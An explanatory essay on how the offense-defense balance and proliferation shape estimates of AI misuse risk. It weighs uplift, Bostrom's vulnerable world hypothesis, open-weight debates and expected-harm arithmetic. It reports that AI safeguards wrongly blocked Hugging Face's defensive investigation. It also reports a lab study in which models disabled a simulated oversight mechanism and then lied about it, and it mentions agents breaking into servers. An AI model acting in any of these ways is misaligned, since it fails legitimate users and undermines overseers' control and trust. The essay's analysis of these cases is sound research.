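# How the offense-defense balance and the spread of AI capabilities affect estimates of AI misuse risk

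## What misuse risk is and what determines its size

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm. Fraudsters use AI systems to write scam messages, and criminals and state-backed groups use them in cyberattacks. Several AI companies have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Estimates of misuse risk differ widely, especially for catastrophes. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how many people will obtain dangerous capabilities as models get cheaper and developers release more of them openly.

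The closest thing to an official account is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report concludes that it remains uncertain whether cyberattackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and it finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall danger from biological and chemical weapons. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so it does not cover models released since. Some of this uncertainty has little to do with any particular model, though. A rise in recorded cyberattacks may come from AI or from better detection, and weapons law and treaties limit what researchers may test and publish.

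### Misuse and misalignment

Misalignment risk is the chance and size of harm from AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe one example of misuse and one of misalignment. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a computer intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decision points. This was misuse because a person wanted the intrusion to happen, even though the software did most of the work. In a laboratory experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. This was a small, staged instance of misalignment. A critic could reply that the instruction invited the behavior, but that explains the false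 statements less well.

Plenty of AI harm belongs to neither category. For example, a system might give a patient wrong medical advice by mistake, with no malicious person or hidden aim involved. In mixed cases, a malicious person sets a system going and it does more damage than that person wanted. It seems simplest to count these as misuse, because none of the harm would have happened without the malicious person.

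### Who can use a model, and how much it helps

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that it learns in training and that turn an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. With a closed model the developer keeps them and users send requests through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse, suspend an account and roll out a fix to everyone at once. With an open-weight model anyone can download the weights, run them on private hardware and modify them. A user can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Hosting sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. (Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves.)

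Open release has benefits, some of which help defenders. Researchers can look for flaws, groups with little money can adapt a model to their needs, and organisations can process sensitive data without sending it to anyone else. Capabilities also spread as prices fall, and they could spread if thieves stole the weights of a closed model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Proliferation is growth, by any of these routes, in the number of actors who can use a dangerous capability.

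Access to an AI model matters only as far as the model helps. This help is called uplift, the increase in an actor's chance of success that comes from using AI. If an attempt would succeed 2% of the time with an internet connection alone and 5% of the time with an AI system as well, the uplift is three percentage points. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses uplift to calculate the yearly harm that an AI assistant would add in one hypothetical case, where novices try to make a pathogen that could start a pandemic. For each amount of time a person might invest, it takes the difference between the chance of success with the assistant and without it. It averages these differences over the amounts of time that people actually invest, then multiplies the average by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success.

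That calculation holds the number of attempts fixed. This is a fair simplification for a company judging its own safeguards, but it leaves out a common worry about proliferation, that AI might lead more people to attempt misuse.

Uplift is also hard to measure. Researchers compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, and for biological weapons they must usually substitute harmless tasks for the real ones. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts were concerned that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge (know-how gained through lab work) make it difficult to set a credible baseline.

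Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. If an equally capable open-weight model is already in circulation, publishing another may add almost nothing. But Bengio and colleagues point out that each release in a long series can add little risk while the total rises substantially.

### The basic accounting

The size of misuse risk comes out of a short multiplication:

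expected harm per year = number of able actors × share of them who try in a year × chance that an attempt gets past defenses × harm per success

"Able" here means having the skill, money and tools to make a serious attempt. The share who try has to be a share of able people, not of the general public, because people who acquire rare skills may be more or less inclined to violence than others. When the harm is death, the result is the number of expected deaths, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its deaths, summed over all outcomes. Very different dangers can have the same average. A danger that kills 100 people every year and one with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a million both come to 100 expected deaths a year, but the second would most likely kill no one during a person's lifetime.

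Published models use versions of the same product. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. It includes attempts because a ransomware gang attacks repeatedly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses six factors for lone actors who try to start an epidemic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds a term for the conditions under which a developer releases the model, because the same capability can carry different risks when the model is offered through an interface and when it is released openly.

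As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people can carry out some kind of attack, 1% of them try in a given year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 200 people. On average, that makes 10 attempts, 0.5 successes and 100 deaths a year. Doubling any one of the four factors doubles expected deaths to 200, and doubling all four multiplies them by sixteen, to 1,600.

| Invented case | Able actors | Share who try | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
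|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 200 | 100 |
| Twice as many able actors | 2,000 | 1% | 5% | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts succeed twice as often | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| Four times as many able actors, but newcomers are clumsier | 4,000 | 1% | 2.5% | 200 | 200 |
| The same, and defenders use the new tools too | 4,000 | 1% | 1.25% | 200 | 100 |
| Four times as many able actors, and easier attacks tempt more people | 4,000 | 2% | 5% | 200 | 800 |

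Some factors can change much more than others. A 60% chance of success cannot double, because it cannot exceed 100%, but the number of capable actors might grow a thousandfold. Expert estimates reflect this difference. When Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity specialists estimate the effect of AI on one attack scenario, the specialists disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities.

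### What the two disputed matters change

The offense-defense balance, roughly how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it, affects the last two factors. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, a shift toward defenders makes attacks "costlier or less consequential". When attacks are costlier, an attacker with a given budget succeeds less often, and when they are less consequential, each success causes fewer deaths. Proliferation affects the number of able actors. Neither the balance nor proliferation directly affects the share who try, so a full estimate also needs a view about human motives.

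This division is a simplification, and the bottom three rows of the table show where it fails. An open release can increase the number of able actors and give defenders a better tool for finding and repairing their weaknesses. It can also bring in less skilled people, which lowers the average chance of success, or encourage people who would not have tried when the task looked hopeless. Righetti's estimates include this last effect. In the scenario where AI coaches people through both laboratory work and planning, twice as large a share of people without a laboratory doctorate would try. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) goes further and treats access, release method and proliferation as parts of the offense-defense question. Keeping the factors separate makes it easier to see where two people disagree, as long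 as nobody assumes that one can change while the others stay fixed.

AI may also affect every factor at once. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm above a baseline with little or no AI. No single factor dominated, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and much of the input came from language models standing in for human experts, so the finding is suggestive at best. Still, it counts against any estimate that changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

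A single average over all actors can also mislead, because actors differ so much. It is better to do the multiplication separately for each class of actor and add the results. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled biological attacks that require several independent steps. They assumed that there are very many weak actors and very few powerful ones, and that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. They found that an attack requiring many steps is more likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

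A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of succeeding at any step, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once. If the task has eight steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.03 among the weak actors and 4 among the strong ones. If it has three steps, those numbers rise to 80 and about 7. Removing five steps therefore less than doubles the expected successes among strong actors but multiplies those among weak actors by about 3,000.

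So the effect of AI depends heavily on how many obstacles it removes. Righetti similarly argues that removing one layer of defense raises the risk somewhat, while removing several can multiply it. Weak actors remain weak if AI helps with one step and leaves the others as hard as before. People who estimate misuse risk therefore argue at length about which steps are hard and whether a language model can help with them. They also argue about which actors to study. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni reports and agrees with the view of Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that work on AI and biology has concentrated too much on the lone "virus terrorist" and neglected states and organised groups.

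### Why the size of misuse risk matters

Much of the practical interest in these numbers comes from the need to divide limited attention, money and skilled people between work on misuse and work on misalignment. Companies try to prevent misuse by restricting access to their models and watching for abusive accounts, and governments can require firms that make DNA to screen their orders. Researchers working on misalignment try to train models that keep to the aims people give them and to catch the ones that do not. Some measures, such as stronger cyber defenses, help with both.

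*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for a company named RobotCorp. The argument allows a probability of 1 in 20,000 for harms without human malice, split evenly between mistakes and scheming, meaning harm that an AI agent causes by covertly working against the people in charge. These are ceilings in a worked example, not estimates, but they can illustrate how the size of misuse risk affects the value of reducing other risks. If they were estimates, and the chance of equally bad harm from misuse were 1 in 1,000, removing scheming entirely would cut the total risk by less than 3%. If the chance from misuse were 1 in a million, removing scheming would cut the total by nearly half.

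The size of a risk does not alone determine how much effort it deserves, since a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less than a smaller one that is easy to reduce. Estimates of misuse risk and misalignment risk are also related, because a misaligned AI system would have to get past defenses too, and anything that makes attacking easy may help it as well as a human attacker.

People disagree about how large misuse risk is. Some think mass-casualty attacks have been rare mainly because they are technically difficult, so AI could turn a rare crime into a leading source of catastrophe. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Others think defenses and practical obstacles will keep the risk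 small, whatever information a chatbot can provide. *AI Biorisk*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that those who want to regulate AI because of this risk often fail to explain how AI would enable untrained people to make a novel bioweapon.

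## The case that spreading AI makes misuse a major catastrophic risk

People who think AI misuse could cause a catastrophe often start from a fact about the present. Some people do try to kill as many strangers as they can, but they nearly always use guns, vehicles or homemade bombs, which do not kill millions. On this view only a lack of skill holds them back, and AI can supply it. Fully spelled out, the argument has five premises:

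1. Some attacks are far cheaper than the defenses against them.
2. Lack of skill is the main thing that now prevents these attacks, and AI can supply the skill.
3. AI that can do this will reach very many people.
4. Among very many people, a few will want mass death.
5. One success can be enough for a catastrophe.

A single kind of attack has to fit all five premises. Scam emails fit the first three fairly well, but a successful scam takes the victim's money without killing them. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city, but it needs material that no chatbot can provide. An engineered pandemic seems to fit every premise, so most people who make the argument have one in mind.

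### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general form of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom's 2019 philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck, and a technology can't be un-invented.

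Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, physicists had no way of knowing that a bomb would be hard to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed every physics department, but the displaced students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method themselves. No one could have removed glass, metal and batteries from the economy. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists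 and people curious to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, society survives under constant surveillance and police raids.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and states also have such a wide range of motives that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, so threats of punishment do not deter them. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's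 population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways a world can be vulnerable. The relevant one here is the type-1 vulnerability, where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. (In the other types, the danger comes from accidents, or from states or ordinary people with an incentive to do damage.) A harder attack can still create a type-1 vulnerability if each success does more harm. Suppose five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years.

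Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that the world is moving toward easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis is about what happens if some attack becomes easy enough, so anyone using it to argue that AI poses a large risk must also show that AI makes such an attack easy.

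### Attacks that cost less than the defense

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned about AI misuse in biology in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His warnings concern AI that he expects to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, not the chatbots available at the time. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" because it has so much potential for destruction and is so difficult to defend. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his reason that defense is difficult, which is that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, vaccinate people and treat the sick.

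Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open models would do it little harm. It also has little reason to tell customers that products like its own could help someone start a plague.

The premise would be false if defenders had cheap measures that worked against any pathogen, including unidentified ones. Bostrom lists better air filtration and outbreak monitoring among the protective technologies worth advancing, and he allows that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. Even a defense that costs a hundred times as much as the attack may be worth buying if the defenders are a thousand times richer than the attacker, so the argument requires a cost gap too large for rich societies to close in time.

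### AI as a substitute for skill

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that biosecurity specialists have often been wrong to take comfort in the tacit knowledge that lab work requires. This knowledge is hard to put into words, so if making a weapon depends on it, a novice with perfect written instructions will still fail. Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives in 2011 without formal expertise. They also review past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses, and conclude that writers can convey much more of the work in text than safety assessments assume.

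From these cases they derive "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe in words. They then tested three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in conversation and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. The working-paper version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), adds that common benchmarks don't measure the help that AI gives to people who already have some skill, a smaller group than the general public but much closer to succeeding.

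This is good evidence that the models could describe the steps correctly, but weaker evidence that a beginner could carry them out, since someone can get accurate advice and still fail in the lab. The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur managed a difficult task, but not how many others tried and gave up, and making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses. Still, the Belfer Center at Harvard, like Brent and McKelvey, describes language models and biological tools as substitutes for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. It treats this lowering of barriers as the most immediate misuse risk.

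The premise could fail in two ways. Some of the necessary skill may be manual, so that no amount of coaching replaces practice. Or the obstacle may be something other than skill, such as money, equipment, materials or the chance of getting caught. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes a version of this objection, arguing that information is only one step and that no harm follows until someone physically makes and releases an agent. That point would apply even to a much better model, although the paper's judgment that language models added little to what the internet already offered concerned the models of 2024. Uplift studies can test how much coaching helps with laboratory work, but they provide less evidence about the other steps.

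### How the capability reaches many people

Training a leading model costs a great deal of money, but individuals may still become a concern because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. The best-known paper to make this argument is *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). It describes performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and p is the resulting model's performance. The money buys a certain number of operations, which produce a certain level of performance. The function f improves over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result.

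An improvement in f lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. It also increases the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In another, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and in 2022 a company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

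Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first and still have better models when others catch up. If the capability is dangerous, only they have it for a while. In cybersecurity, they might use that time to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

The lead protects other people only where defenders can use it to build defenses. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They also expect the lead to shrink where performance approaches a ceiling, beyond which more compute adds little. At that point the leaders can still run many more copies of their models than an individual can, but whether this is enough for defense depends on how strongly the field favors attackers. Even where a defense is possible, companies may have no commercial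 reason to build it, and it may need legal permission to work inside sensitive networks or to monitor private messages.

Two things can shorten the warning period. One is that some dangerous capabilities may first appear in specialized models that take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. The other is the release of weights. In the basic version of their model, people can use only AI they have trained themselves, so an individual has to wait years for costs to fall. Once a leading developer publishes its weights, that individual has the capability the same day.

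The premise that AI capabilities will spread is hard to dismiss because it takes only one developer to publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A license that forbids harmful uses helps little, since the developer often cannot enforce it. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step on their own, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as their number grows, even if the step is very unwise.

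The premise would be false if developers kept the most capable models closed, with safeguards that worked, until defenses were in place. It would also be false in practice if the models that matter stayed too expensive for small groups to run. A long lag between closed and open-weight models would weaken the premise without refuting it, because defenders would have more time. The premise also has to hold for people able to cause harm with a model, not just for people able to run one. A billion people might run a model while only ten thousand could do the laboratory work with its help.

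### A few who want it, and one who succeeds

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He bases the figure on human variety rather than survey or crime data, arguing that for almost any terrible act, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He also mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Amodei thinks most lone attackers are disturbed and therefore unpredictable, so he takes little comfort from the fact that a biological attack seems a poor way to achieve any sane goal.

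The premise can be true even if such people are rare. It would be false if people who want mass death almost never had the patience to work on a difficult project for a year. Someone too disorganized to finish the work may remain so even with an excellent tutor. The premise would also be weaker if most people who say they want everyone dead would not go through with it.

The last premise makes even small numbers frightening. Suppose that 1% of Bostrom's 8,000 people try to cause mass death in a given year, and that each has a 1% chance of success. That makes 80 attempts and an average of 0.8 successes, or about a 55% chance of at least one success that year. If each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance, the yearly chance falls below 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can accept that thousands of people want mass death and still think the risk is small if attacks remain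 hard.

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of such people would not help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need in order to devastate civilization. The number could be anywhere from one to hundreds of thousands, so he spreads his probabilities evenly over the orders of magnitude. A thousandfold range contains about ten halvings and a millionfold range about twenty, so a single halving covers only a tenth or a twentieth of the range. This result depends on assuming almost nothing about the technology. For a specific threat that would succeed perhaps once a century, halving the number of people who try would roughly halve the risk.

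The premise that one successful attack is enough would be false if most deliberate outbreaks died out or met a quick response. It also doesn't hold for every type-1 vulnerability. In the easy-nukes case, it would take hundreds of separate attacks to devastate civilization, so police could prevent much of the harm by stopping most of them. If attackers had a pathogen that could kill billions, police would have to stop every attack. Bostrom therefore thinks that once such a technology has spread, only extremely effective surveillance and policing could make the world safe, and he leaves open whether this would be worth the danger of tyranny. Pilz and colleagues would rather act before the capability spreads. They propose that developers share the weights of advanced models only with responsible researchers, and that governments prepare to restrict the most offense-dominant capabilities early.

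## The case that defenses and practical obstacles keep misuse risk small

People who expect misuse risk to stay small mostly agree that AI capabilities will spread, and some think no government could prevent it. But they doubt that having a capable model is enough to cause a catastrophe. An attacker still needs materials, hands-on skill, reliable accomplices and secrecy. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more money and can use AI too. If they are right, the number of people with access to a dangerous model could grow a thousandfold with little change in the number able to carry out an attack or in their chance of success.

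### What information leaves undone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI may lower some information barriers to biological attacks. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they point out that an attacker must still buy materials, get access to specialized equipment and have tacit knowledge. In their view, anything that blocks those steps works equally well whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a library.

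A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a plot needs four things to go right, and a typical plotter has a 30% chance of finding correct information, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of managing the lab work and a 20% chance of staying organized and undetected. If these are independent, the plot succeeds 0.06% of the time. An AI that supplied perfect information and nothing else would raise that only to 0.2%, because removing an obstacle that people already pass with probability p multiplies the chance of success by 1/p, which here is about 3.3. If plotters found correct information only 1% of the time, the same AI would make success a hundred times more likely. So the debate over whether information is "the bottleneck" is about how likely the people who would try are to find correct information without AI.

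The calculation assumes that AI helps with only one step. This may understate the risk, because doing the work faster also helps a plot stay secret. If a plot has a 10% chance of discovery each month, it stays hidden for a year about 28% of the time and for six months about 53% of the time, so an AI that halved the time needed would nearly double the odds of staying hidden. But some of the risk of discovery comes from purchases, and a faster project needs the same purchases, so the gain may be smaller.

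The optimists also think that people who want mass death are few and seldom competent. Bostrom's figure is about 8,000 such people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 had the skill, money and patience for a serious attack, and this ability were unrelated to intent, the expected number of people with both would be below one. It would be lower still if people who want mass death tend to be disorganized. But if AI gave one person in 100 the ability, the expected number would rise to 80. The optimists' argument therefore depends on AI being a poor substitute for patience and judgment as well as for knowledge.

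### The marginal-risk framework

In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce was preparing a report on open-weight models, and researchers disagreed sharply about how dangerous they were. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought much of the quarrel came from people answering different questions. They proposed a procedure, adapted from computer security, for estimating how much risk open models add:

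1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, compared with closed models or with older tools such as web search.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition, allowing for new defenses, some of which may use AI.
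6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Criminals wrote scam emails aimed at particular people long before language models existed, and mail filters look for suspicious messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A demonstration that a model can write a convincing scam email therefore doesn't show added risk by itself. A researcher would also need evidence that model-written emails get past the filters more often, or that criminals send so many more emails that the defenses fail.

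Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six could not by themselves show an increase in risk, but did not claim they were wrong. They also analyzed two cases themselves. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the added risk low, because such tools had existed for years and defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the added risk considerable, because users could tune open models to depict a specific person, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and nobody could withdraw them.

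*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia, restated the framework's six steps within months. Marginal risk became a problem when AI companies used it to judge their own releases, because the result depends on the baseline. A company can compare its new model with a world without modern AI, or with the most dangerous model already available. The second comparison hides the gradual buildup of risk that Bengio and colleagues describe. Ten successive releases that each add 10% to the risk look harmless individually, but together they multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

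*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that a single company lowering its safeguards could lead many others to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline also has a drawback, since it could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It regards the problem as unsolved. The framework remains a good way to check whether a study of one model shows anything, but it is much less useful for deciding when a long series of releases has gone too far, and it was never offered as a complete method for making release decisions.

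### Defenses downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for relying on defenses outside the model in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that harm depends on context a model often lacks. Someone planning an email scam might ask a model to summarize public social media profiles, then to write a persuasive message. Marketing staff make the same requests every day. The criminal purpose lies only in how the attacker combines the results. A model that refused everything a scammer might want would therefore be useless to honest customers, while a more permissive one would also help scammers.

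They conclude that the main defenses belong downstream, where an attacker has to act on the model's output. For email scams, these are mail filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training. For software attacks, they are programs that find and repair flaws, and for biological weapons, they are controls on procurement and the screening of orders. They think training a model to refuse still has some value because it deters casual attackers.

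The scam example suits the argument unusually well because every request in it looks innocent. Someone who asks for help making a virus more lethal reveals much more, and refusing would hinder few honest users. Some specialists have good reasons to ask, but they are few enough that a company could check who they are. So the argument seems strong for fraud and much of cybersecurity, but weaker for the biological cases that worry people most.

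Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses for developers or a ban on open-weight models. Because knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Such policies also encourage dependence on a few models, and a flaw in one could expose every product built on it. If the weights leaked, a society that had counted on keeping them secret would be badly prepared.

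They prefer what they call resilience, the capacity to take a shock without severe harm. Their measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who want to adopt AI, and open model releases. They concede that open releases would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore recommend them cautiously and say that policymakers should be ready to change course.

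Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as an example of defenders adapting to powerful tools. These programs feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, and they have long found flaws at a scale no human can match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years were still difficult, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

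Defenders' greater wealth helps only if it reaches the places under attack. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Much of their case is therefore that defenses could keep the risk small if someone paid for them, so the risk could still be large if nobody does.

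### The open-weights letter and Amodei's answer

The dispute became a public fight in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 triggered it, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models.

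On July 24 a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 25 signatories that day, according to Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026). It had 77 by the time Amodei replied on July 27, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 on August 3, according to Microsoft.

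Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own systems. On security, the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control or easily trace modified copies. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when good models are free, which is a reason to check their security claims but does not make them false.

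In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei said that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was again biology, where he fears that attackers could work quickly from widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, and he thinks this requirement would have to be global to work.

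The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested, since neither wants a ban. They disagree about who must prove what. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to show that a model is safe enough before they release it. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when each instance of harm is small, but it is a poor rule for a pandemic, because the first instance could be catastrophic.

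The programmer who blogs as antirez replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks, because the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading AI company. He may be right, but his argument is mainly about accidents and is little help in estimating how many attackers a release would equip.

### The complaint from security teams

Some people who defend computer systems think that restricted access to AI models already hurts them. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and security chief of the AI security startup Aisle, grants that restrictions raise attackers' costs and slow the spread of skills to people who could not otherwise attack, even if they do not stop the best-equipped states. But she objects that defenders need the same skills, since a team cannot decide which flaw to fix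 first without understanding how an attacker would use it. She adds that attackers can ignore budgets and procurement rules, while defenders are always short of time, staff and tools. In her view, small organizations suffer most, because large ones can hire people to do what the AI would have done.

An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives the complaint some support. After agents run by OpenAI broke into its servers, the company tried to investigate with leading closed models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company switched to open-weight models. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more generally that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, though the company has an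 interest in the success of open models.

The incident shows that crude safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency. A developer could fix much of that by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions, without releasing the weights to everyone. The incident does not show that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers overall. That would require evidence about attackers who gave up or were less successful because of the restrictions. Baloo thinks that defenders should gain more in the long run but that the current momentum favors attackers.

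Restrictions also matter less if attackers can soon get similar models elsewhere. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve offensive AI for well-meaning users. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing weak infrastructure.

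### Which claims would survive much stronger models

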